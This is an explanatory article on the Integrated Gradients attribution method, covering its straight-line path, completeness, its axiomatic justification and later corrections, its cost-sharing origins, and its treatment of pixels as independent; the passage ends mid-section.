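# The Straight-Line Path in Integrated Gradients: How It Treats Pixels as Independent and What That Costs

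## How Integrated Gradients assigns credit to pixels

Integrated Gradients explains a neural network's output by dividing it among the network's inputs. In an image classifier, which scores an image for each of many possible labels, the inputs are pixels. The method produces an attribution map, a list of numbers giving each pixel's share of the score for one label. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced the method at Google in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). In *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Sarpong and Commey still rank it as the most widely used path method. Path methods add up gradients along a chosen path from a reference image to the real one.

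Integrated Gradients uses the simplest path, a straight line from a reference image to the actual image. Each pixel changes at a constant rate along this path, regardless of the other pixels. But neighbouring pixels in real photographs are closely related, and classifiers work by combining pixels. Researchers disagree about how much this matters, and their disagreement is hard to follow without the method's arithmetic, which is short.

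### What the map is for

People use attribution maps mainly to check whether a model gets its answers for sensible reasons. The official tutorial for TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, runs Integrated Gradients on a photograph of a fireboat spraying water. The classifier labels the photograph correctly, but the map gives more credit to the water cannons and jets than to the boat, so the classifier may do worse on fireboats that aren't spraying water.

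Sundararajan and colleagues tried the method on a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. The credit fell on a few small spots that seem to be lesions. It was positive around the rim of a lesion and negative inside, meaning that the interior pixels lowered the score. They inferred that the network relies on the lesion's boundary. They suggest that retina specialists could use maps of this credit when deciding borderline cases.

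### Why the gradient at the input fails

The obvious way to assign credit to a pixel is to use its gradient, the rate at which the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter and every other pixel stayed the same. In a linear model, the gradient is the pixel's coefficient, and multiplying it by the pixel's value gives exactly what the pixel adds to the output. Gradient times pixel value therefore seems like a reasonable measure of the pixel's credit in a deep network too.

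Sundararajan and colleagues show what goes wrong with a network that has a single input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, returns its argument when that is positive and 0 otherwise. The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) therefore rises with slope 1 from x = 0 to x = 1, then stays at 1. If we compare the input x = 2 with x = 0, the output has risen from 0 to 1, and only x could have raised it. But the gradient at x = 2 is zero, so the gradient method gives x no credit.

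This flattening is called saturation, and it is common in real classifiers. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) plots the output of Inception V4, an image classifier, as a photograph fades in from a reference image. The score for the correct label rises early, then levels off and barely changes by the time the photograph is complete. In TensorFlow's fireboat example, the curve largely flattens over the last 40% of the path and ends at a probability of about 40%. A gradient at the finished photograph therefore measures the network's response at a point where the output has mostly stopped changing.

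### The baseline, the line and the formula

Integrated Gradients collects gradients along a whole path to the input image, so it needs a starting point. Sundararajan and colleagues draw on how people assign blame, which is by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the supposed cause. Because a pixel always has some value, the method represents the absence of signal with a reference image called the baseline. For object recognition they propose an all-black image, though they grant that an image of pure noise would also qualify. They advise checking that the model's score at the baseline is close to zero, so that the attributions divide up the score itself and not merely a difference between two scores.

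Write x for the input image, x' for the baseline and α for a number between 0 and 1. The straight-line path consists of the images

x' + α(x − x')

The path starts at the baseline when α = 0 and reaches the photograph when α = 1. In between, every pixel has moved the same fraction α of the way from its baseline value to its final value. With a black baseline, when α = 0.5, a pixel with final brightness 0.8 has brightness 0.4, and a pixel with final brightness 0.2 has brightness 0.1. The images along this path are dimmed copies of the photograph. Broad outlines and fine texture appear at the same rate, which *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) criticizes.

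For a model F, the attribution of pixel i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x' + α(x − x')) / ∂xᵢ] dα

The first factor, xᵢ − x'ᵢ, is the distance pixel i moves. The integral is the average of the pixel's gradient over all the images on the line, since α runs over an interval of length 1. The pixel's credit is therefore its distance times its average gradient. The distance appears because the method measures how the output changes as α increases, and each small step in α moves pixel i by (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) times that step. The gradient at each α is taken at an image in which all the other pixels have also moved a fraction α of the way, so they can affect pixel i's credit even though they don't affect its path.

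In the one-input example, the distance is 2. The slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second half, so its average is ½. The attribution is therefore 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the total rise in the output.

Because the first factor is the difference between a pixel's value and its baseline value, a pixel that equals the baseline gets zero credit, however much the model relies on it. With a black baseline, the black parts of a killer whale get no credit. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives a medical example in which a baseline of zero stands for "missing" in a patient's record. A blood sugar level of zero would be fatal, but it gets no credit for the model's estimate of the patient's risk.

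### Completeness

The attributions always sum to F(x) − F(x'), the model's output at the input minus its output at the baseline. This property is called completeness. To prove it, let g(α) be the model's output at the image a fraction α of the way from x' to x. By the chain rule, the slope of g at α is the sum, over all pixels, of (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) times the gradient for pixel i at that image. Integrating this slope from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x'). Integrating the sum one pixel at a time gives each pixel's attribution, so the attributions add up to the same difference.

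Completeness guarantees that the credit assigned to the pixels adds up to the model's output at the input minus its output at the baseline. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) points out that all path methods share this property and differ only in the path. The total depends only on the two endpoints, so completeness cannot separate a good division of the total from a bad one. Choosing the straight line takes further requirements, such as equal credit for pixels that play equal roles.

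Completeness is also a property of the signed attributions, which the usual pictures do not preserve. A colour pixel has three values, each with its own attribution. TensorFlow's tutorial sums the absolute values of these attributions for display, which turns negative credit into positive. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* sums the three attributions first and then takes the absolute value. It also caps the largest values so that they do not obscure the rest.

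### The sum that software computes

Nobody has a closed expression for the integral in a large network. Software replaces it with a sum over m evenly spaced images on the line:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ₌₁…ₘ ∂F(x' + (k/m)(x − x')) / ∂xᵢ

With m = 1, the sum contains only the input itself, and with a black baseline the formula reduces to gradient times pixel value. In the one-input example, this gives 0, as before. Five steps use the points x = 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The slope is 1 at the first two points and 0 at the others, so the attribution is 2 × 2/5 = 0.8. Twenty-five steps give 0.96, compared with a true value of 1.

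Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral. They recommend adding up the attributions, comparing the total with F(x) − F(x'), and increasing m if the two disagree. Their highly nonlinear translation network needed 100 to 1,000 steps, and TensorFlow's tutorial warns that the number can reach the thousands. *XU-RS* (2026), a study of language models, used 512 points for most of its baselines and 2,048 for five of them. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains graph-based models of the Earth system, reports that completeness still varies significantly at four steps.

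The *Integrated Gradients* implementation in Captum, a PyTorch library, defaults to 50 steps and a zero baseline. It uses Gauss-Legendre quadrature, a rule that chooses the positions and weights of the points for accuracy, rather than spacing them evenly. It reports the completeness gap only when the user requests it.

*A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) contains a short proof that the gap equals the numerical error of the integral for the total. The gap is therefore a sound test of the total, but a weaker test of single pixels, because an overestimate on one pixel can cancel an underestimate on another.

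### Two pixels by hand

Suppose a model has two pixels and computes F = 2x₁ + x₂, with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0). The line between them consists of the points (α, α). The gradient is 2 for the first pixel and 1 for the second everywhere on this line, so the average gradients are also 2 and 1. Each pixel's value changes by 1 from baseline to input, so the attributions are 2 and 1. Their sum is 3, which equals F(1, 1) − F(0, 0).

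The credits in this example don't depend on the straight-line path. If we fully brighten the first pixel before changing the second, the first still gets 2 and the second gets 1, because neither gradient involves the other pixel. The same is true of any additive model, F = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂), however curved the two functions are. On every path, each pixel gets gᵢ(xᵢ) − gᵢ(x'ᵢ), the change in its own term. The choice of path can affect the credits only when the effect of one pixel depends on the value of the other.

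Whether two pixels tend to be bright together in real photographs doesn't affect the credit they get, because the Integrated Gradients formula uses only a model, an input and a baseline.

### Dependence and interaction

Dependence between pixels is a statistical or causal relation in the data, regardless of how a model uses the pixels. In a photograph of a clear sky, for example, if one pixel is blue, the next is very likely blue too.

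Dependence of this kind is strong enough that designers of image encryption have to destroy it. Otherwise, as *RGB-D Image Encryption Using a Hyperchaotic System and Quaternion Gyrator Transform* explains, an attacker could work out the rest of a picture from a small part. The dependence also extends beyond skies. *Cloud Diffusion Part 1* (2025) describes regular correlations between neighbouring pixels in large image collections that mix people, animals, vehicles and landscapes.

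Interaction is the part of a model's output that comes from combinations of pixels and is not a sum of single-pixel effects. For example, a dark pixel may raise the score for "car" when the surrounding pixels form the rest of a wheel, but have no effect on the score when it is in a patch of shadow.

*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) cites a car detector in the classifier InceptionV1 that responds to windows above and wheels below. The same parts in the opposite positions suppress it.

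Interaction and dependence can each occur without the other. The model F = 2x₁ + x₂ has no interaction even if its two pixels are neighbours in a blue sky, and a model that multiplies two unrelated pixels has interaction without dependence. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) illustrates the difference with house prices. Longitude and latitude interact. They are of limited use separately but highly predictive once the model combines them with the other features, because together they fix the exact location. Closeness to the ocean is an example of dependence. It is useful by itself, but a model that has longitude and latitude doesn't need it, because they already determine it. The paper also constructs a case in which the two effects cancel. Each of two variables predicts half of the variation in an outcome and together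 they predict all of it, as if there were neither dependence nor interaction, although both are present. The paper's scores measure predictive power over a whole population rather than shares of one output, but the example shows how easily a single number per feature can hide both effects.

Papers in this literature use "independent" to mean either a lack of dependence between features or a lack of interaction, which causes confusion. Michiels and colleagues are referring to dependence when they write that Integrated Gradients implicitly assumes independent features along the path, and their main examples are genes that regulate other genes. In *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019) are referring to interaction when they contrast features that act in conjunction with features that act independently. They expected interactions to be widespread in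 deep networks because such networks readily build filters out of pixels.

Sundararajan co-wrote both this paper and the 2017 one, which had left the subject open. The 2017 paper's conclusion claims some progress on the relative importance of input features but adds that "we have not addressed the interactions between the input features".

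## The axioms that lead to the straight line

Sundararajan and colleagues defended the straight line by argument because they distrusted the available experiments. One common test alters the pixels with the most credit and measures how far the network's score falls, but the score may fall only because the altered image is unlike those the network was trained on. Another test measures how much credit lies inside a box drawn around the object, but the surroundings may also be valid evidence for the prediction, such as the leaf under a butterfly. Sundararajan and colleagues could think of no test that separated a faulty attribution method from a faulty model or from the effects of altering the image, so they started from axioms, which are properties that any attribution method ought to have.

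The 2017 argument for the straight line has two steps. Four axioms narrow the choice to path methods, and a further axiom, symmetry preservation, then picks the straight line. Both steps contained mistakes, and fixing them requires extra axioms.

### An origin in cost sharing

The mathematics comes from economics, where the problem is how to split a bill when the total is not the sum of what each customer would cost alone. Aumann and Shapley supplied the theory in 1974. According to the survey *The Aumann-Shapley prices* (2009), its first application was a set of telephone rates in 1978. *An Application of the Aumann-Shapley Prices for Cost Allocation in Transportation Problems* (Samet, Tauman and Zang, 1984) describes a producer who starts from nothing and increases all goods together, in fixed proportions, up to the final quantities. The price of a good is its marginal cost, the cost of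 producing slightly more of it, averaged over the whole process. If goods are pixels and the cost is the classifier's score, this is Integrated Gradients with a black baseline.

Their freight example shows why such prices are useful. Two depots each hold 20 units, and destinations A and B each need 20. Shipping a unit from the near depot costs 10 to A and 15 to B. From the far depot, it costs 1,000 to A and 1,500 to B. The cheapest plan supplies B from the near depot and A from the far one, for a total of 20,300. Charging each destination for its own shipments would bill A 20,000 and B only 300, although A is cheaper to reach from both depots. Charging every unit its marginal cost at the full order, 1,000 for A and 1,005 for B, would raise 40,100, almost twice the real cost. The gradient at the input fails in the same way because it describes only the end of the path from the baseline to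 the input.

When both deliveries grow together from 0 to 20 units, the near depot supplies everything until each destination has 10. Up to that point, the marginal cost is 10 for A and 15 for B. After it, the marginal costs are 1,000 and 1,005. The averages are 505 and 510, so A pays 10,100 and B pays 10,200, for a total of 20,300.

### Four axioms that lead to paths

On a general path, write γᵢ(t) for the value of pixel i at time t, with t running from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The pixel's attribution is

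Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ [∂F(γ(t)) / ∂xᵢ] × γᵢ'(t) dt

where γᵢ'(t) is the speed at which the pixel is changing. On the straight line this speed is always xᵢ − x'ᵢ, which gives the formula for Integrated Gradients. All path methods satisfy the four axioms that Sundararajan and colleagues start from.

Implementation invariance requires equal attributions for any two networks that give the same output for every possible input, however differently they compute it. These two formulas are an example:

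f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

f and g always give the same output, and at the input (3, 1) with baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives credits of 1.5 and −0.5 for both. DeepLift and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, two methods that pass the score backwards through the network layer by layer, give different credits for f and g because they replace gradients with finite differences, for which the chain rule generally fails.

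The dummy axiom gives zero credit to a pixel that never affects the output. In *Characterization of additive cost sharing methods*, Moulin and Vohra (2003) write that people should not pay for costs they are not responsible for. In cost sharing, the axiom rules out fixed shares and shares proportional to demand. For images, it rules out dividing the score equally among pixels or in proportion to their brightness. Moulin and Vohra also describe a competing principle, that equal demands should cost the same. Post offices follow it when they charge the same for rural and urban letters.

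Linearity requires that if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions must be the same weighted sum of theirs. Consider a method that gives the whole score to the pixel that contributes most. At the input (1, 1), it gives (2, 0) for the model 2x₁ and (0, 1) for the model x₂. For their sum, 2x₁ + x₂, it gives (3, 0), but linearity requires (2, 1). A method that adapts its path to the model generally breaks linearity too.

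Completeness, the remaining axiom, rules out the plain gradient. Sundararajan and colleagues also state a weaker requirement, Sensitivity(a), under which a pixel must get some credit if the input and baseline differ only in that pixel and produce different outputs. The gradient fails even this requirement in the saturated one-input network.

Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that only path methods satisfy all four axioms. They relied on a theorem in Friedman's *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing* (2004), which represents cost-sharing methods as sums of path methods. Moulin and Vohra's version, for demands in whole units, makes it easier to see where the paths come from. They consider methods in which adding two cost functions also adds each customer's shares, and prove that any such method is a weighted average of simple billing schemes. Each scheme raises the demands from zero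 to their final amounts in steps that are the same for every cost function, and bills the extra cost of each step to one customer.

So far, a scheme could charge any customer for a step. Suppose one step raises a customer's demand from 2 to 3, and the cost depends only on that customer's demand, jumping from 0 to 1 when it reaches 3. Every other customer is a dummy, so this customer must pay for the step. The same reasoning applies to every step, so each customer pays for the cost increases that occur while their own demand is rising. The path formula is the continuous version of this rule.

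### Repairing the step from axioms to paths

Friedman's theorem assumes that costs are smooth and never fall as demand rises, and that nobody's share is negative. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) points out that none of these assumptions holds for neural networks in general. Brightening a pixel can lower a score, so attributions must be allowed to be negative. Once negative attributions are allowed, the four axioms also permit paths that double back.

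For example, take F = x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). A path could brighten pixel 1 and then pixel 2, darken them in the same order, and brighten them again in the same order. The output depends on pixel 1 only while pixel 2 is bright, and during that time pixel 1 only darkens, so pixel 1 gets −1 and pixel 2 gets 2. These sum to 1, as completeness requires, but pixel 1 has negative credit even though brightening a pixel never lowers the model's output. An average over monotone paths, on which no pixel reverses direction, cannot give negative credit in such a model.

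Lundstrom and colleagues repair the theorem with an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no attribution be negative if the output never falls as pixels move from their baseline values towards their input values. For smooth models, the methods that satisfy this axiom along with linearity, completeness and the dummy axiom are exactly the averages of monotone path methods. The result extends to networks with ReLU and max functions, as long as the attribution exists and the paths do not run along kinks, where the gradient is undefined. They leave open whether the original axioms lead at least to averages of path methods, monotone or not.

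The same mismatch undermines uniqueness claims in two papers that Sundararajan co-wrote in 2020.

### Why symmetry picks the straight line

Infinitely many monotone paths remain, and symmetry preservation is meant to decide between them. Two pixels are symmetric in a model if swapping their values never changes its output. If they also have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, the axiom requires them to get equal credit. This rules out brightening pixels one after another in a fixed order. In the model x₁x₂, brightening pixel 1 first doesn't change the output, so pixel 2 would get all the credit.

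Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, draw the path for this model as a curve in a square, running from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Pixel 1's credit is the area under the curve, and pixel 2's is the area above it. The diagonal gives each pixel half. On the curve x₂ = x₁², pixel 1 is ahead between the endpoints but gets only 1/3 of the credit, while pixel 2 gets 2/3. The lagging pixel gets more because more of its increase happens when the other pixel is already bright, which makes the lagging pixel's gradient larger.

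The symmetry proof extends this example to any monotone path on which every pixel goes from 0 to 1:

1. If the path is not the diagonal, two pixels have different values at some moment. Call the one with the higher value i and the other j.
2. Take the longest stretch of the path around that moment on which pixel i stays ahead. The two pixels have equal values at the start of this stretch and again at its end. Call these values a and b.
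3. Construct a test model whose output is (xᵢ − a)(xⱼ − a) while both pixels are between a and b, and is constant on the rest of the path. Swapping the pixels never changes its output, so they should get equal credit.
4. If the pixels moved together, each would get (b − a)²/2. But the gradient for pixel i is xⱼ − a, and pixel j is behind, so pixel i gets less than this. The gradient for pixel j is xᵢ − a, and pixel i is ahead, so pixel j gets more.
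5. The credits are unequal, so the path does not preserve symmetry. Only the diagonal does.

The 2017 proof is less rigorous than this. Its test model has two contradictory values when one pixel is below a and the other is above b, as Lerma and Lucas noticed. In the fourth step, the proof also compares only the gradients, although the two pixels may be moving at different speeds. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) fixes both problems. Its test model is again a product, xᵢxⱼ, held constant below a² and above b².

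The test model must contain an interaction, because every path gives the same credits in an additive model. The case for the straight line therefore depends on how to divide the credit for a combination of two pixels, which the 2017 paper set aside.

### Pixels with different endpoints

Sundararajan and colleagues concluded that Integrated Gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry. Lerma and Lucas showed that this doesn't follow, because the axiom applies only to pixels that start at the same value and end at the same value. With a black baseline, it requires two pixels to change together only if they are equally bright in the photograph.

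Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a short counterexample:

γᵢ(t) = x'ᵢ + (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × t^((xᵢ − x'ᵢ)²)

Pixels with the same endpoints have the same exponent and move together, so this method preserves symmetry. But if one pixel goes from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 0.5, their exponents are 1 and 0.25. At t = 0.5, the brighter pixel has covered 50% of its distance and the darker one about 84%, so the path is curved.

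Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also tried a stronger axiom. If two pixels are symmetric in the model, swapping their values in both the input and the baseline should swap their credits. Curved paths can satisfy this too, as long as the path for the swapped values is the mirror image of the original path.

Lerma and Lucas call their own counterexample artificial and see no reason to abandon the straight line unless a curve can be justified. Later researchers had justifications for using curves. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) and *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) both argue that their curved, model-dependent paths preserve symmetry.

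Lerma and Lucas also tightened the conditions for completeness. The 2017 paper requires only that the model be continuous and have a gradient almost everywhere. Cantor's staircase, which rises from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero almost everywhere, shows that this is too weak. Lerma and Lucas require that the model's rate of change have an upper limit and that the gradient exist at almost every point of the path itself. The model max(x₁, x₂) fails the second condition if both pixels go from 0 to 1, since it has no gradient anywhere on the diagonal. Samet and colleagues used the same function in 1984 to show where Aumann-Shapley prices fail.

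### Averages over several paths

Even a correct symmetry theorem for single paths would not cover methods that average over many paths. The best known is Shapley-Shubik, which switches pixels from their baseline values to their input values one at a time, in every possible order, and averages each pixel's credit over the orders. Each order is a monotone path, and averaging preserves linearity, completeness and the dummy axiom. The average also satisfies symmetry, because every order that puts pixel i before pixel j is matched by one with the two swapped.

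Sundararajan and colleagues compare Integrated Gradients with Shapley-Shubik on the model min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). On the straight line the pixels are at (α, 3α), so the minimum is always x₁. Only pixel 1 has a nonzero gradient, so Integrated Gradients gives (1, 0). Shapley-Shubik averages over the two orders in which the pixels can switch from baseline to input. If pixel 1 switches first, the output stays at 0 until pixel 2 switches, so pixel 2 gets 1. If pixel 2 switches first, pixel 1 gets 1. The average is (1/2, 1/2). Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between the two answers somewhat subjective.

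"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" objects to Shapley-Shubik mainly on practical grounds. The pixels of a 100 by 100 image can be switched in 10,000! possible orders, and even one order takes 10,000 runs of the network. The paper also raises the possibility that images with only some pixels switched might be so unlike the training images that the credits would be misleading.

The two methods are more closely related than the example suggests. *On the Discrete Version of the Aumann-Shapley Cost-Sharing Method* (2005) explains that the same averaging over orders produces Aumann-Shapley prices if each unit of each good counts as a separate player. For an image, this means dividing each pixel's change into many small increments and shuffling all the increments together. At any point in a typical shuffle, all the pixels have completed nearly the same fraction of their change, so the path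 stays close to the straight line.

Economists have found no method that combines the advantages of Aumann-Shapley and Shapley-Shubik. Friedman and Moulin's *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus* shows that scale invariance, which makes shares independent of the units of measurement, leads to Aumann-Shapley when combined with average-cost pricing for interchangeable goods. It leads instead to averages over orders, the family that includes Shapley-Shubik, when combined with demand monotonicity, the principle that demanding more should never reduce a customer's bill.

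Integrated Gradients violates demand monotonicity, as the function min(x₁, x₂) shows. With pixel 2 fixed at 3, a pixel 1 value of 2.9 gives pixel 1 a credit of 2.9 and pixel 2 none. If pixel 1 rises to 3.1, its credit drops to zero and pixel 2 gets 3. For the same change, Shapley-Shubik's credit for pixel 1 rises only from 1.45 to 1.5. Lundstrom and colleagues prove more generally that Integrated Gradients can be hypersensitive to small changes in the image when a model contains ReLU or max functions.

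### What the 2025 theorems establish

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn replace the original uniqueness claim with four others. Under each, Integrated Gradients is the only qualifying method within a stated class, for stated models. In the table, "any attribution method" means any rule that takes an input, a baseline and a model and gives each pixel one number. A model is analytic if a power series can reproduce it around every point, which excludes ReLU networks.

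| Axioms | Class of methods | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry preservation, affine scale invariance | Methods with a single monotone path | Analytic models and networks with ReLU or max |
| Linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality | Any attribution method | Analytic models and networks with ReLU or max |
| Linearity, completeness, dummy, symmetric monotonicity | Any attribution method | Analytic models; networks with ReLU or max if non-decreasing positivity also holds |
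| A rule for products of powers, continuity under Taylor approximation | Any attribution method | Analytic models |

For networks with ReLU or max, the theorems apply only where Integrated Gradients is defined, so they do not cover max(x₁, x₂) on the diagonal.

Affine scale invariance means that changing the unit of one input, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, leaves the attributions unchanged if the model is adjusted to match. This axiom closes the gap that Lerma and Lucas found. Symmetry requires the path to be the diagonal when every pixel goes from 0 to 1. Rescaling each pixel separately turns that diagonal into a straight line between any two images, so the pixel that goes from 0 to 0.5 can no longer follow its own curve.

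Scale invariance is easier to justify for a patient's record, which mixes temperatures with blood pressures, than for an image, in which all pixels share one unit. Requiring invariance only when all pixels change unit together would not single out the straight line. It would also allow some curved paths, such as one in which each pixel's exponent depends on its distance from the baseline divided by the largest such distance in the image. The theorem also considers only single paths. Shapley-Shubik satisfies both symmetry and scale invariance, so only that restriction excludes it.

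Proportionality excludes Shapley-Shubik. It requires each input's credit to be proportional to its value when the model depends only on the sum of its inputs and the baseline is zero. For example, the model (x₁ + x₂)³ outputs 64 at the input (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives 16 and 48, in the required ratio of 1 to 3, but Shapley-Shubik gives 19 and 45. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality looks more sensible for investors sharing a return than for a machine-learning model.

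Under symmetric monotonicity, if model A responds to pixel j at least as steeply as model B responds to pixel i everywhere between baseline and input, then pixel j must get at least as much credit per unit of distance in A as pixel i gets in B. Integrated Gradients satisfies this because its credit per unit of distance is the average gradient.

The last characterization starts with models that multiply powers of the pixels' distances from the baseline. In these models, each pixel's share must be proportional to its exponent. Continuity then extends the rule to any analytic model through its Taylor series, which approximates the model by sums of such products. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think it unlikely that a single best method exists, and they offer the axioms as a guide to the contexts that suit Integrated Gradients.

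Apollo Research's post *Interpretability* proposes another axiom, for use inside networks, which requires attributions to behave sensibly when the coordinate axes rotate. If one axis points straight from the baseline to the actual values, it should get all the credit. The post, which still relies on Friedman's theorem without the 2022 correction, argues that this leaves only the straight line. It justifies the axiom on the grounds that a network's hidden layers have no natural set of axes, unlike an image, where each axis is a pixel. A commenter rejects completeness itself, arguing that no sensible method can deliver it. A reply defends completeness as the property that keeps attributions properly normalized.

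### What the axioms leave out

None of these axioms involves the data distribution, a pixel's position or its neighbours. Suppose we shuffle the pixels of every photograph in the same way and add a first layer to the classifier that undoes the shuffle. Each pixel keeps its credit, even though pixels that were side by side may now be far apart. Any information about which pixels belong together has to come from the model's gradients.

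The axioms also ignore dependence between pixels. Implementation invariance requires equal attributions only for models that agree on every possible input, including images that no camera would produce. Suppose two neighbouring pixels are equally bright in every photograph. The models x₁, x₂ and (x₁ + x₂)/2 then give the same output for every photograph, and for every dimmed copy on the line from a black baseline. If both pixels have brightness 0.8, Integrated Gradients still gives (0.8, 0) for the first model, (0, 0.8) for the second and (0.4, 0.4) for the third. The dummy axiom requires a zero for any pixel the model does not use, however closely that pixel follows one it does use.

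## In what sense the path treats pixels as independent

The straight-line path leaves out dependence between pixels, just as the axioms do. On this path, pixel i follows the course

γᵢ(α) = x'ᵢ + α(xᵢ − x'ᵢ)

The right-hand side contains only α and the pixel's own two endpoint values. If we replaced the rest of the photograph, pixel i would still have the same brightness at every α.

Michiels and colleagues find an implicit assumption of independence between pixels in Integrated Gradients. They write each pixel's course as a function of α and, if another pixel causally influences it, of that pixel's course too. The derivative ∂γⱼ/∂γᵢ then measures how pixel j's course responds to pixel i's. Integrated Gradients implicitly sets this derivative to zero for every pair of pixels.

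### What the zero means

Pixels i and j can change together along the path even when the derivative is zero. Suppose a model's output is the brightness of pixel 2, and a photograph has brightness 0.8 at pixel 1 and 0.6 at pixel 2. From a black baseline, the path is (0.8α, 0.6α). Both pixels brighten together only because both depend on α. Integrated Gradients attributes 0 to pixel 1 and the full 0.6 to pixel 2.

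Now suppose we know that light spills from one part of the scene to the other, so that half of pixel 1's brightness reappears at pixel 2. We can then write pixel 2's course as 0.5γ₁ + 0.2α. This still equals 0.6α, so every image on the path is unchanged. But the derivative is now 0.5, and 0.4 of pixel 2's brightness comes from pixel 1. Causal integrated gradients, which Michiels and colleagues propose, would move that 0.4 of credit to pixel 1. The independence assumption is therefore about how the method accounts for a pixel's movement, and we can drop it without changing any image on the line.

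The path's treatment of pixels as independent is also not a statistical hypothesis that someone could test on photographs. Statistical independence matters more directly for Shapley methods, which have to fill in a value for each absent pixel. Sarpong and Commey distinguish between drawing these values without regard to the pixels that are present and drawing them from images that match those pixels. They note that the two approaches agree only when the features are mutually independent. Suppose two neighbouring pixels are always equal, and are 0.2 in half of all images and 0.8 in the other half. If pixel 1 is present at 0.8, the first approach gives pixel 2 an average of 0.5, while the second gives it 0.8.

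Integrated Gradients with a fixed baseline does neither, because it contains no probability distribution. Its path also wouldn't look more natural if pixels were independent. Every pixel in a half-dimmed copy of an image has a brightness of at most 0.5. If each pixel were equally likely to have any brightness from 0 to 1, regardless of the others, a random image of 10,000 pixels would have that property with probability 1 in 2 to the power of 10,000. Real scenes do sometimes get darker all at once, because their pixels depend on one another.

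### Pixels move in lockstep

The method varies all pixels together, since they share the same α, although the word "independent" also suggests that it varies them separately. Each step changes every pixel by the same fraction of the difference between its baseline and input values, so pixels with a larger difference change more. *Guided Integrated Gradients* describes this as incrementing all pixels identically, which is accurate only for the fractions.

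From a black baseline, the straight-line path produces dimmed copies of the image, which *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2016) used to develop the method. Dimming preserves brightness ratios, so a pixel four times as bright as its neighbour in the photograph is four times as bright in every copy except the completely black one. The difference between the two pixels shrinks, so an edge stays in place but gets fainter.

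Other baselines don't preserve these ratios. Starting from white, two pixels that end at 0.8 and 0.2 are at 0.9 and 0.6 halfway along. The ratio of their distances from the baseline stays constant at 1 to 4.

In *TIMING*, Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) make what looks like the opposite complaint to Michiels and colleagues'. They work with time series, in which each input is a measurement at some moment. On the path from a zero baseline, all the measurements scale up together, so each one keeps its relation to past and future values. Integrated Gradients therefore never tests how the model responds when such a relation breaks. Their alternative keeps randomly chosen stretches of the series at their real values while the rest rises from zero, and averages the results over many such choices.

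They compared the two methods on a model that predicts patient deaths from hospital records. They removed the 50 points with the largest attributions one at a time and added up the changes in the model's predicted probabilities. Their method scored 0.366 and Integrated Gradients 0.342, each with an uncertainty of 0.021, so breaking the relations made little difference, at least on this measure.

Both complaints can be correct, because the line preserves the proportions in one particular input without following the rule that produced them. Whether a rule survives depends on its form:

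- If pixel 2 is always half as bright as pixel 1, every dimmed copy obeys the rule.
- If pixel 2 is always 0.2 brighter than pixel 1, a photograph with values 0.5 and 0.7 has a halfway copy with values 0.25 and 0.35. The gap has shrunk to 0.1.
- If pixel 2 is always the square of pixel 1, a photograph with values 0.8 and 0.64 has a halfway copy with values 0.4 and 0.32. The rule would require 0.16.

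If an exact linear relation between pixels holds at both endpoints, it holds all along the line. Other relations usually fail somewhere in between. Even a relation that holds along the whole line has no effect on the credits, as with the two equally bright neighbours in the previous section.

### Interactions still affect the credits

Other pixels still influence pixel i's credit, because the method takes gradients at images where those pixels have also moved part of the way from the baseline to their final values. For the model x₁x₂ with a black baseline, pixel 1's gradient at each point on the path is the current brightness of pixel 2. If the photograph has values 0.8 and 0.2, pixel 1 gets a credit of 0.08. If pixel 2 is 0.6 instead, pixel 1 still rises from 0 to 0.8 in the same way, but its credit is 0.24.

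Sundararajan, Taly and Yan found that in darker copies of a photograph of a reflex camera, the pixels on the camera mattered most. The region above the camera gained importance as the copies brightened. A pixel's gradient can thus change a lot along the line, but because all the pixels brighten together, the sequence can't show which of them caused the change.

Methods that remove one pixel at a time handle interactions less well. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* warns that removal can exaggerate or understate a feature's effect, depending on whether the model needs several features together or can make do with any one of them. Three models illustrate this. Each outputs 0 when both pixels are black and 1 when both are fully bright:

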